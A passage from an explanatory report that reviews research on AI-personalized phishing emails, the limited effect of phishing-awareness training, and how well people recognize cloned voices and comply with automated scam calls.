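Personal details made an email more convincing when they were right and less convincing when they were wrong. One participant noticed a mention of lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans," and another had no events coordination team like the one in the email. Vague details also raised suspicion. Results were most lopsided for the channel, with people writing that they would look for a document in Microsoft Teams rather than follow an emailed link, or that they would expect a phone call about such a matter. Many found requests to verify a password suspicious however they were worded.

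People were almost evenly split on urgency, with some thinking a 48-hour deadline made an email more realistic and others seeing the pressure as a warning. Several were put off by stock phrases and text that sounded mechanical. That reaction may help people catch some careless AI-written phishing, but many honest colleagues now use the same tools to write email, so sounding like AI is poor evidence of fraud.

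All of the emails were phishing, and the participants knew it. The comments therefore show what makes people suspicious, but not how often the same reactions would lead them to reject a legitimate email. Saying in a survey that you would click has no consequences, so the rates are weak evidence of how people behave with a real inbox. About 93 percent of participants were somewhat or very confident that they could detect phishing, but Francia and colleagues found no clear link between confidence and how people responded.

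Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed 70 people recruited online five emails each, two of which were genuine business messages. For half of the participants, the other three were AI-written spear phishing based on strangers' Instagram posts. For the other half, they were real phishing emails from an industry database. On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, the real phishing averaged 4.44 and the AI-written phishing 2.75. The group that saw the AI-written phishing gave the genuine messages an average of 3.11, rating them slightly more suspicious than the phishing.

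Among the 35 AI emails, those that seemed more personalized tended to seem less suspicious, with a correlation of −0.49 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A credible sender had a similar effect. The most suspicious emails were mainly threats, romantic approaches and offers of something in exchange for information, which are more likely to look odd coming from a stranger.

However, participants were reading emails meant for someone else, so they couldn't tell whether the personal details were true or notice the sort of mistake that gave away the lesson plans. The honest emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may have seemed odd themselves. The researchers also removed links and personal identifiers from every email, which took away evidence that a careful reader would use. The study shows that people without context can't separate good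 AI phishing from honest mail from the text alone, but it doesn't show how well the real targets would have done.

### Which signs still help

The evidence is strongest against judging an email by its surface features. Good spelling, a correct name and a professional tone now take a criminal almost no effort, so they should not reassure anyone, although their absence can still be a reason for suspicion. Urgency and threats are still suspicious too, but their absence doesn't make an email safe, since the Braunschweig invitations worked without threats.

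The sender's address has kept more of its value as a warning sign. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, the sender was the most common reason for suspicion, because the researchers had to use their own web domain. A criminal can use a language model to imitate a bank's writing, but still doesn't control the bank's domain. Attackers can, however, register a lookalike address or take over a real account, and at Braunschweig one in ten people clicked even though the emails came from outside addresses. Academics often get email from strangers at other institutions, so an unfamiliar address gave them little reason for suspicion.

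Context cues have held up best because attackers must know how a particular workplace operates to avoid raising suspicion. They may find someone's job title and research interests on a public web page, but rarely who approves invoices or that the IT department never sends links. Context cues become less reliable when attackers have read a company's internal email, for instance after taking over a colleague's account.

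| Sign | When the reader finds it | When the reader doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or grammar errors | Some reason for suspicion | No reassurance |
| Generic greeting | Weak, because honest mail has them too | No reassurance |
| Urgency or threats | A reason to check | No reassurance |
| Wrong or vague details about the reader's work | A strong reason for suspicion | Little reassurance, as correct details may be public |
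| Unfamiliar or mismatched sender address | A reason to check, though routine in some jobs | Some reassurance, unless someone has taken over the account |
| Unusual request or channel | The best reason for suspicion | Some reassurance, less where odd requests are normal |

The gradings for context cues are based on people's explanations and on reasoning about what criminals can find out. None of these experiments measured real clicks while varying only how well the request fit its context, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

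Employers have some control over whether a phishing email looks out of place. A participant in the study by Francia and colleagues distrusted an email because their workplace does not send messages asking staff to update their own accounts. The cue existed only because the employer followed this practice consistently and the employee knew it. If a company's real HR department sends surprise surveys from an outside vendor, with a link and a Friday deadline, a phishing email that does the same will not look unusual.

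## Does phishing-awareness training protect people?

Employers prepare staff for phishing mainly by training them. An annual awareness course is a mandatory online lesson for all employees, usually videos and a quiz. In embedded training, the employer sends simulated phishing emails throughout the year, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Regulators and insurers encourage training. The US Department of Health and Human Services, for example, recommends that medium and large healthcare organizations run annual courses and monthly simulated attacks.

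*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) traces embedded training, which shows people a lesson right after they click a simulated phishing email, to work by Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and others in the late 2000s. They drew on the ideas from learning research that people learn better by doing a task than by reading about it, and that feedback helps most right after an error. Someone who has just clicked has the email in front of them and a reason to care, so they should remember the lesson better than a video they watched months earlier. This works only if the person reads the lesson and later applies it to an email that looks different.

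Critics argue that phishing-awareness training was already weak before criminals had AI tools, and that AI makes it weaker. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, because the trials mainly used simulated phishing emails that people had written or that came from training companies' template libraries.

### A trial with 19,789 hospital employees

Ho's team analyzed a trial at UC San Diego Health, whose security staff sent employees one imitation phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The data cover 19,789 full-time employees, randomly divided into five groups. Four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked. Each group's page was either general or about the email they had clicked on, and either plain text or an interactive exercise with questions. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error page that didn't mention phishing. The hospital sent ten emails in four orders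 within every group, so a tempting email in one month could not make one kind of training look worse than another.

| What the email was about | Clicked, no training | Clicked, average of the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Compromised login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
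| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across the ten emails, about 14 percent of untrained staff and 12 percent of trained staff clicked, an exact gap of 1.7 percentage points. UC San Diego's public summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, states that training made people 2 percent less likely to click. That confuses percentage points with percentages, since a drop of 1.7 points from 14 percent is roughly one click in eight. Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks. It put the odds of clicking 9.5 percent lower for trained staff, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 percent. The benefit is probably real,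 but small.

The choice of email mattered far more than training. Across all groups, the click rate ranged from 1.8 percent for the Outlook reset to 30.8 percent for the vacation policy. Dameff and Mirian (2025) said "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate" in their security conference talk about the trial, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*.

Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once, up from about 10 percent after the first email. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth. A weakness of embedded training is that it teaches only those who click, about a tenth of the staff in a typical month. Everyone else got no lesson, including many who would click later. The 1.7-point average therefore includes many people who had not yet seen a training page, so the effect on those who had seen one could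 be larger.

However, over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the format, between 37 and 51 percent lasted no measurable time, although some of those employees may have had browser settings that blocked the timer. Employees pressed the button to confirm completion in only 24 percent of sessions. Boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the cause, because people finished 23 percent of their first sessions and 24 percent of later ones. Ho and colleagues think employees treat security as secondary to their work.

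The most encouraging result is that people who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who received an exercise but did not finish it. Careful employees may be more likely both to finish an exercise and to avoid phishing, in which case the exercise taught them little. The researchers point out that finishing a plain-text page had no such benefit, although careful people would presumably finish those too. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing an exercise is probably a better sign of a careful person. Employees had to answer every question to finish an exercise, but only had to reach the bottom of a plain-text page.

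Plain-text pages may even have done harm. Each additional page an employee finished was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of a later click. But only people who keep clicking can finish several pages, and the model's adjustment for earlier clicks may not fully account for this.

Every employee also had to take the annual course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers instead compared employees by how recently they had taken it, and found that people who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue. Earlier studies had found that gains on security quizzes disappear within four to five months, and in one case within a month, so a useful course should have made recent participants less likely to click than overdue ones. The result is strong evidence against a benefit that fades, but it doesn't rule out a small lasting one, because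 even overdue employees had usually taken the course before.

### Results from other workplaces

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tracked 14,773 employees of a company with logistics, finance, transport and IT businesses for 15 months from July 2019. Employees who fell for a simulated phishing email were sent to a page that explained the mistake and offered optional exercises. They later fell for more simulated emails than employees who got no training. One possible reason is that they took the page as a sign that the company's systems would catch real attacks too.

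*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up at a partner company, where training did reduce later failures. The researchers sent 4,554 employees three imitation phishing emails over six weeks. A short notice warning of consequences for failing again worked at least as well as the training page, even though it taught nothing about phishing. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder that phishing exists. In interviews, even the employees who failed the most tests said they learned nothing new from the page.

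*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a similar test at an American financial technology firm, where 12,511 employees completed the study. One group watched lecture videos and took a quiz, a second also did interactive exercises, and a control group was not trained until afterward. Each person received one simulated phishing email within three months. The click rate was 10.5 percent among trained employees and 9.8 percent among untrained ones.

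The paper's title is stronger than this comparison supports. The firm had to train most staff to comply with regulations, so the control group had only 462 people, about 45 of whom clicked. With so few clicks, the true effect of training could be anywhere from lowering the click rate by about two percentage points to raising it by three and a half. That range includes a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health. Together, the two trials make a large benefit unlikely but don't settle whether there is a small one.

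Email difficulty again affected click rates more than training did. Rozema and Davis rated their emails on the Phish Scale, and the click rate rose from 7.0 percent for easy emails to 8.7 percent for medium and 15.0 percent for hard ones.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined whether imitation phishing tests might do harm. They used records of 17 campaigns that a large research university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Among people who clicked on one email, 20 percent also clicked on the next, compared with 9 percent of those who hadn't clicked. Part of that gap must reflect lasting differences between people, because an administrator who opens invoices from strangers all day will click more than a colleague who rarely gets outside mail, regardless of training.

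The researchers tried to separate these differences from the effect of clicking and then seeing the training page. When they modeled each person's stable tendency to click, the estimated increase in the chance of clicking next time was 1.4 percentage points. When they also reweighted the data for each person's history, it was 7.1 points. They treat these figures as the likely lower and upper bounds. Because every clicker at that university saw a training page, the data can't show whether the page made things worse or merely failed to help.

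The increase may have occurred because a harmless test teaches people that clicking is harmless. In support of this, the increase was larger among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page (8.0 points) than among those who left within ten (6.9 points). It almost vanished when the page both explained how the email had played on the reader's emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report such messages. But pages with that explanation appeared only after emails that played on curiosity, which the study separately links to fewer repeat clicks. The kind of email may therefore account for some of the apparent benefit.

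### The case for training

Many studies have found that people recognize phishing better after a lesson, but most of those Ho's team reviewed were laboratory exercises with volunteers. Participants in one spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas most hospital employees left within seconds. Some workplace studies also found falling click rates, but several had no untrained group, so the rates may have fallen only because the later emails were easier. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) used a more careful design than most, with a baseline round before any mandatory training and no email sent to the same person twice in the year. Varying the emails stops people from recognizing a test, but it also makes changes over the year harder to attribute to training.

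A study of 7,089 Korean organizations found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training. Organizations that invest in training probably also invest in filters, software updates and security staff, so the training may not be the cause.

If the benefit comes from reminders, employers have a reason to keep sending tests. Lain and colleagues found in 2024 that training the next day worked as well as training on the spot, which suggests that teaching people at the moment of error matters less than the theory predicts. Neither rewards for reporting nor compulsory training for the people who failed most often clearly improved results. An employer who accepts these findings could replace the lesson with a brief notice to save time. The trial ran for only six weeks, though, so it can't show how long a reminder's effect lasts or whether people start to ignore monthly reminders.

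Employees' reports of suspicious messages are a better argument for training. During the 15-month study that began in 2019, employees used a button in their email program to report suspicious messages thousands of times. Their reports exposed hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before, and often let the security team spot a new campaign within minutes. Ho's team didn't measure reporting, so their trial may understate what training achieves.

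However, the evidence that training increases reporting is weak. At the financial firm, 9.7 percent of trained employees and 8.9 percent of untrained ones reported the email, a difference that could easily be chance. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by a training page raised later reporting by 0.8 percentage points, against an overall reporting rate of 5.6 percent. Half of the reports at the financial firm came within 21 minutes, but people also click quickly. Of the firm's 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, nine were reported before anyone clicked, typically by about half an hour. Reports are therefore most useful when the security team can remove the message from other inboxes almost immediately.

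AI personalization makes that harder. Francia's team found that people are less likely to report an email that contains personal details. Even when someone does report one, a security team can't search for copies if every recipient got a different text, though it can search for other things the messages have in common. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught their AI-personalized emails by the sender names, which they had reused across recipients. A criminal could avoid this by also varying the sender names.

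Supporters also argue that the trials tested dull training and that better formats would do more. Their best workplace evidence is the 19 percent result for interactive exercises. But the financial firm made its interactive exercises mandatory, which largely removes the bias that arises when careful people are more likely to finish. In groups of about 6,000 people each, employees who did the exercises clicked 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 10.6 percent for those who only watched lectures. The firm's exercises may have been worse than the hospital's, but the result suggests that much of the 19 percent was due to differences in who chose to finish.

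AI tools can also tailor the lessons. In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), Qu, Singh and colleagues tested a system that scans a user's suspicious emails and has a language model choose lessons to match. Of the 51 students in their pilot, 18 used the system, 18 used a commercial training platform and 15 got no training. After half an hour, everyone took a 25-question quiz. The average scores were 93 percent with the tailored lessons, 85 percent with the commercial ones and 82 percent with none, so the tailored group got about three more questions right than the untrained group. A quiz taken minutes after a lesson is weak evidence of how the same students would handle a phishing email months later, a weakness shared by the older laboratory studies.

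*TrainShield* (2026) describes a prototype that starts a lesson when the user visits a web page with suspicious features, such as a very long address or one with odd hyphens. A language model writes the lesson and a quiz about that feature, at a basic or advanced level. This training uses real risks instead of staged ones, but it still teaches people to look for surface flaws, and criminals can avoid long addresses as easily as misspelled words.

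### What a small reduction is worth

Even a 1.7-point drop would prevent about 340 clicks per mailing across all 19,789 hospital employees. How much that helps depends on the attacker's goal, because someone trying to break into the organization may need only one employee to click.

If n people each click independently with probability p, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. AI-personalized emails at Braunschweig had a click rate of 10 percent, which would fall to 8.3 percent if training lowered it by 1.7 points.

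| People who receive the email | At least one click, at 10% | At least one click, at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 82% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

Training prevents one click in six, but with 20 targets it lowers the chance of at least one click only from about 88 to 82 percent. Lowering that chance to 50 percent would require a click rate of about 3.4 percent, roughly a third of the starting rate. Real clicks are not fully independent. If one employee warns the others, for example, several potential clicks are prevented together, and the chance of at least one is lower than in the table.

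This calculation can also make training look worse than it is, because it treats a single click as a disaster. If only 30 percent of people who click then enter a password, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 46 percent without training and 40 percent with it. If only one click in 100 leads to a loss, the chance of a loss falls from about 2.0 to 1.7 percent, which is nearly the full one-sixth reduction. Training therefore prevents the largest share of harm where other defenses already stop most clicks from causing any, and the smallest share in the organizations that rely on it most.

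### Does AI make training weaker?

The closest thing to evidence comes from TU Braunschweig, which had run two awareness campaigns in 2024 whose results Czybik and colleagues could compare with those of their own experiment.

| Campaign | Recipients | Delivered | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password, 2024 | Academic staff | 3,652 | 5.3% |
| Webex password, 2024 | Other staff | 2,607 | 7.0% |
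| File-sharing password, later | All staff | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Survey invitation written by AI, later | All staff | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| AI-personalized, later | Staff with public information | 3,177 | 10.0% (of emails sent) |

They suggest that employees were getting better at spotting generic phishing, whether written by people or AI, but that training had not prepared them for personalized emails. The numbers fit this explanation, but they also fit others.

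The two campaigns in 2024 used different stories and went to different groups of staff, and both stories differed from the later ones. The vacation and Outlook emails at the hospital show how much changing the story alone can affect a click rate. The researchers add that more people may have been on vacation or had inactive accounts during the later campaign.

The mix of recipients also changed. The later generic emails went mostly to employees without a public profile, who clicked less often than those with one (3.6 percent versus 5.9 percent). If the generic emails had gone to both groups in proportion to their size, the click rate would have been about 4.8 percent rather than 3.9 percent. The combined rate for the 2024 campaigns was 6.0 percent, so the change in recipients may account for around two-fifths of the apparent improvement.

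Even a perfect comparison over time couldn't show that AI weakens training, because everyone at Braunschweig had received training material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that untrained staff would have clicked on 6 percent of generic emails and 12 percent of AI-personalized ones, while trained staff clicked on 4 and 10 percent. Training would then lower the click rate by two percentage points for both kinds of email, so AI would not have weakened it in absolute terms. If untrained staff would also have clicked on 10 percent of the personalized emails, training would have done nothing against them. The Braunschweig results fit either case. Distinguishing the two cases would require randomly assigning staff to four groups, trained or untrained and sent either generic or personalized emails.

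The trials give only weak evidence about how well training works against harder emails. At the hospital, it did almost nothing against the vacation email but lowered clicks on the equally tempting dress code email by about three points. At the financial firm, training seemed to help more with hard emails than with easy ones, by about nine points, but that estimate is fragile because it depends on perhaps 170 untrained employees who got a hard email. All of these emails were templates, and Rozema and Davis say researchers still need to test whether training can prepare people for AI-written phishing.

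AI's effect on phishing-awareness training probably depends on why the training works. Lessons about spelling mistakes and clumsy greetings lose their value when criminals stop making those errors. Any benefit from reminders to be careful should survive better because it doesn't depend on a particular flaw, though it was small to begin with.

Trainers could also teach skills other than spotting flaws. Francia and colleagues recommend lessons on verifying and reporting requests. They also propose comparing training tailored to people's jobs with generic training, which their own study did not do. In *AI Goes Phishing*, BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the Braunschweig experiment, asks employers to include personalized attacks in their training. Employers could afford this at $0.03 an email, but they would have to collect personal information about their own staff, as the criminals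 do. At Braunschweig, that required approval from data protection officers and the staff council, and the researchers checked every email by hand and removed four that were unsuitable.

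## Can people tell a cloned voice or a faked face from a real one?

The FBI's advice to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice is cue-spotting for phone calls. Whether it protects anyone depends on three separate questions: whether the voice sounds human, whether it sounds like the person the listener knows, and whether the listener does what the caller asks.

A caller posing as someone's daughter has to sound like her, but one posing as a bank employee only has to sound human, because the customer has never heard the employee speak. Whether a voice is human is also weak evidence of whether a call is honest, since some fraudsters use their own voices and honest companies now use AI voices on their phone lines. Someone who could detect every synthetic voice would still fall for ordinary con artists and would hang up on some genuine calls.

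### Does the voice sound human?

The answer depends on the kind of synthetic voice. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used ElevenLabs software to clone 40 real speakers from about four minutes of recordings each, and to generate 40 generic voices that copied nobody in particular. Three groups of 50 people in Britain then heard single sentences and judged whether a human or AI had produced each one.

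| Voices the group heard | Real voices called human | Clones called human | Generic AI voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three kinds | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Researchers use d-prime to separate skill from general suspicion. It measures how well listeners tell real voices from synthetic ones, and it is 0 when they call both kinds human equally often. A listener with a d-prime of 1 and no leaning either way is right about 69 percent of the time. For clones, d-prime was 0.10 in the second group, which heard only real and cloned voices, and 0.13 in the third, which heard all three kinds, so listeners could barely tell clones from real voices. For generic voices, it was 1.30 in the first group. The published value for the third group, 2.93, is hard to reconcile with the percentages in the table, which imply roughly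 0.9, but either figure is well above the one for clones.

The researchers removed background noise and breaths from all the recordings and chose human ones without stutters or hesitations. This made the comparison fair, but it also took away cues that might have helped listeners recognize the real speakers. Even so, the headline of Queen Mary University of London's press release, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is too broad, because listeners identified many of the generic voices as AI.

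Listeners did somewhat better in an experiment with less polished speech. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs software, using only two short recordings of each person. Some clips were scripted sentences and others were answers to open-ended questions. The 300 listeners recognized 61 percent of the clones as AI and 67 percent of the real voices as human. They were more accurate with longer clips and unscripted speech. Six recordings, all of real voices, were classified correctly by everyone who heard them. Five of the six were unscripted, with background noise, mouth clicks and many instances of "um" and "ah."

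Filler words and pauses are poor evidence that a caller is human when a fraudster can add them. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote short openings for scam calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, with filler words, pauses and repetitions in the script. Two human speakers and two commercial AI voices read the same words. The 22 listeners identified only 37.5 percent of the 16 clips correctly, often with moderate or high confidence. They relied heavily on pauses, filler words, cadence and emotion, all of which the AI voices reproduced.

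Twenty-two listeners and four voices are far too few to estimate how often people are fooled. The AI voices were stock voices, not clones of real people, so the experiment can't show whether an AI voice can pass for a particular person. Bhatti and colleagues report a d-prime near zero, which by itself would mean about 50 percent correct, the same as guessing. But listeners scored 37.5 percent, so their impressions tended to be wrong. The two human speakers may have sounded stilted because they were reading someone else's hesitations aloud.

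*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares two versions of an online game in which people judged whether speech clips were real or fake. The 2021 version had 472 players and 13 speech systems, and the 2026 version had 1,768 players and 138 systems. Players caught 73 percent of the fakes in 2021 and 71 percent in 2026, but the share of real clips they correctly accepted fell from 73 to 64 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have mainly become more distrustful of real speech, not worse at hearing flaws.

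The likeliest explanation for their figures is that the fakes improved while the players became warier, and the two changes roughly canceled out. If players had only become more suspicious, they should also have caught more fakes. At the 2021 level of skill, people who wrongly reject 36 percent of real clips would catch about 80 percent of the fakes, but these players caught 71 percent. Their d-prime, a measure of how well they could tell real clips from fakes, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. Müller and Choong also found that players caught only 61 percent of the fakes from commercial services, which criminals can easily get, compared with 75 to 77 percent from some older kinds of system.

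The strongest sign of general suspicion comes from a survey about scam calls. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults one recorded call or transcript each. According to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, participants recognized 70 percent of the AI voices as AI but only 24 to 46 percent of the human voices as human, depending on the condition. The 70 percent therefore seems to reflect suspicion rather than skill at telling the voices apart.

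| Study | Synthetic voices called AI | Real voices called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 73% | 27% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71% | 36% |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones without generic voices | 42% | 38% |
| Heiding and colleagues, survey | 70% | 54–76% |

A listener's suspicion is more useful when the gap between the two columns is larger. In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, the gap was small or even reversed, so participants' impression that a caller was AI was almost useless as evidence. False suspicion would also be far more common in a real week of phone calls, when most callers are honest, than in these experiments, where typically about half the clips were fake.

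Practice helps a little. Players in the game saw the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent among those who had played more than 15, then leveled off. Some of that gain may have come from better players playing longer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 Mandarin speakers listened to about 12 minutes of stories labeled as human or AI. Their judgments barely improved between tests before and after the training, but recordings after it showed clear differences in their brain responses to human and AI speech.

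Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, found a similar mismatch. Their 47 participants marked the parts of recordings that they thought were synthetic. They did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, yet they rated its qualities, such as how mechanical or expressive it sounded, differently from those of real speech. People may therefore hear differences without recognizing them as signs of synthetic speech. Longer training might help them do so, but it would have to keep up with new speech systems, and people on a frightening phone call are unlikely to listen as carefully as participants in a lab.

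In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to judge clones of well-known newsreaders while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally reduce their accuracy, and watching related news footage during the clip improved it. This is only mildly reassuring about the effects of distraction, because a simple memory task is much milder than the fear that a kidnapping call produces.

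### Does it sound like the person?

A cloned voice can sound slightly artificial and still pass for a particular person, especially if the listener isn't thinking about AI. In a separate test, Barrington and colleagues played 304 people pairs of clips with different words and asked only whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and 83 percent of the time when one was a clone. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11 percent, so listeners weren't just saying yes to every pair.

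These listeners compared two strangers' voices, heard a moment apart. A mother who gets a call from someone claiming to be her son compares the voice with decades of memory, which could help her notice that the intonation is slightly off. Her memory could also mislead her, because people who expect to hear someone they know may fill in what is missing. Banks that let customers log in by voiceprint have a related problem, but they use software to compare the voices.

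The evidence on familiar voices is thin and mixed. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played 28 Spanish listeners real and cloned clips, including some from interviews with Spanish celebrities. Listeners were right 76.7 percent of the time when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9 percent when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. A celebrity's voice is also much less familiar than a relative's. An earlier survey of 200 people, which the paper cites, found accuracy of about 80 percent for familiar voices and 50 percent for unfamiliar ones.

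A review by Gohsen and colleagues describes an experiment in which students who knew their professor's voice in person recognized a clone of it as fake only 37 percent of the time. The students could also answer "no idea," so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

Close acquaintances seem to react differently to voice clones than strangers do. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of them rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the speakers rated the clones about the same as the recordings or worse, and they rated a clone more favorably the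 closer it seemed to the real person. This suggests that friends notice imperfections, but it doesn't show that they would recognize the voice as fake, because the study measured impressions rather than detection.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the experiment closest to a family emergency scam, and also the smallest, with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent a voice for cloning, and the other got a call in that voice that appeared to come from the speaker's usual phone number. The researchers describe the combination as highly persuasive. A sample this small can show that clones sometimes work on people who know the speaker, but not how often. The study also can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the familiar number. The only immediate defense participants could think of was a code word between relatives or friends.

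Whether a parent can reliably recognize a clone of their own child's voice is therefore an open question. The conditions of a real scam make it harder. Deborah Del Mastro first heard the supposed voice of her daughter in tears, and sobbing gives a mother little ordinary speech to compare with memory.

Barrington and colleagues propose drawing the caller into a longer conversation with open-ended questions, since longer and unscripted clips were easier to classify. The experiment in Spain supports this, because listeners caught 71 percent of the cloned Spanish interviews but only 51 percent of the audiobooks. Two other results weaken the case. When the Berkeley team tested the idea on 30 more people, participants were more accurate on unscripted clips than on scripted ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. When listeners judged whether two clips came from the same person,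 longer clips made them more likely to say yes.

All of these clones came from software that reads text aloud. When a criminal speaks live through voice-conversion software, which changes one person's speech into another's voice, the pauses and stumbles are real. An open-ended question may still help, but mainly because the criminal might not know the answer.

### Do people do what the voice asks?

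A caller doesn't have to sound human to be trusted. In the study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners rated the generic AI voices as more trustworthy than the real ones, 57.9 against 53.8 on a 100-point scale, even though they later identified most of the generic voices as AI. The difference is small, and listeners gave these ratings before the researchers told them some voices were synthetic. How people act on a call has to be measured separately from whether they can recognize an AI voice.

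In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built an automated caller that worked much like the one Group-IB found in Mexico and spoke in a stock synthetic voice. They recruited 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a sheet of company details, some public and some sensitive. Each participant answered three calls. Two were harmless, and in the third the software tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number, all fictitious. Participants did not know the callers were automated.

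Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52 percent) gave away the sensitive detail. The researchers ran the experiment in four rounds of 60 people, with a stronger warning each time.

| Instructions to participants | Gave away the detail |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
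| Same, with a video saying that phone fraudsters had targeted the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The effect of the warnings depended on the detail being protected. When participants had only a general instruction to protect sensitive information, 17 of 20 gave out the chief executive's phone number. When the instruction listed direct phone numbers as an example, 8 of 20 did. For passwords, the general instruction alone cut disclosures from 14 of 20 to 8, probably because people already know that passwords are secret. An employer who tells staff to "be careful with sensitive information" may therefore leave them to guess what that covers. The groups were small, so a few different responses would change these proportions a lot.

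The last warning added little to the examples, and a third of the participants who received it still disclosed the detail. The share could be lower among real secretaries, because the participants had nothing to lose, the data were invented and answering callers helpfully was their job in the exercise. Other features probably made the warnings look more effective than they would be at work. Participants read them minutes before the calls, whereas an employee may have last heard one months ago. The researchers also ran the rounds one after another without randomly assigning people to them, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

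Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 61 refused outright and 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email to the company's general address or offering to transfer the call to a colleague. The software usually gave up then. The researchers had instructed it not to insist too much and to end the call if the person seemed unwilling, because earlier versions had pushed so hard that the calls became long and expensive. A human criminal might have argued, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well people hold out under pressure. The researchers put the cost of each successful call at between $0.50 and $1.16.

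The main experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether AI callers are more or less persuasive than people. The survey by Heiding and colleagues does include human voices. Its five scams were messages about a Mastercard account and a Gmail account, a donation request, a police story aimed at a grandmother, and a call from a sister in distress. Across all five, 16.5 percent of participants said they would or might comply. For the call in the sister's cloned voice, the figure was 36.1 percent. The odds of complying with that call were more than five times those for the Mastercard call, which implies that only about one in ten would or might comply with the Mastercard call.

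These percentages count people who answered "unsure" as complying, and no one had to send money. People are likely to behave differently with a real sister on the line. Everyone in that condition apparently heard the same cloned voice and had to imagine it was their sister's voice, so the result reflects the story at least as much as the clone. The donation request, which was read by a human and involved no family connection, got 32.6 percent compliance, nearly as much as the sister's request.

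Heiding and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other rating, whether or not they believed the caller was AI. Some of that link is nearly automatic, since someone willing to pay will naturally describe the caller as persuasive. But it fits other evidence that people can suspect a caller is a machine and still do as it asks. The researchers recommend that awareness campaigns teach people to recognize manipulation instead of synthetic speech.

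They also estimate what such calls would earn. At US wages, a human caller would lose about $27 an hour, while the three best-performing AI systems would make $1 to $3 an hour and take 226 to 655 days of nonstop calling to repay the roughly $16,000 cost of building the software. US wages are the wrong comparison for gangs that force trafficked people to make calls, and the estimated earnings depend on how survey answers translate into payments. The estimate suggests that AI callers were barely worth using with the voices in the survey, but this would change quickly if prices fell.

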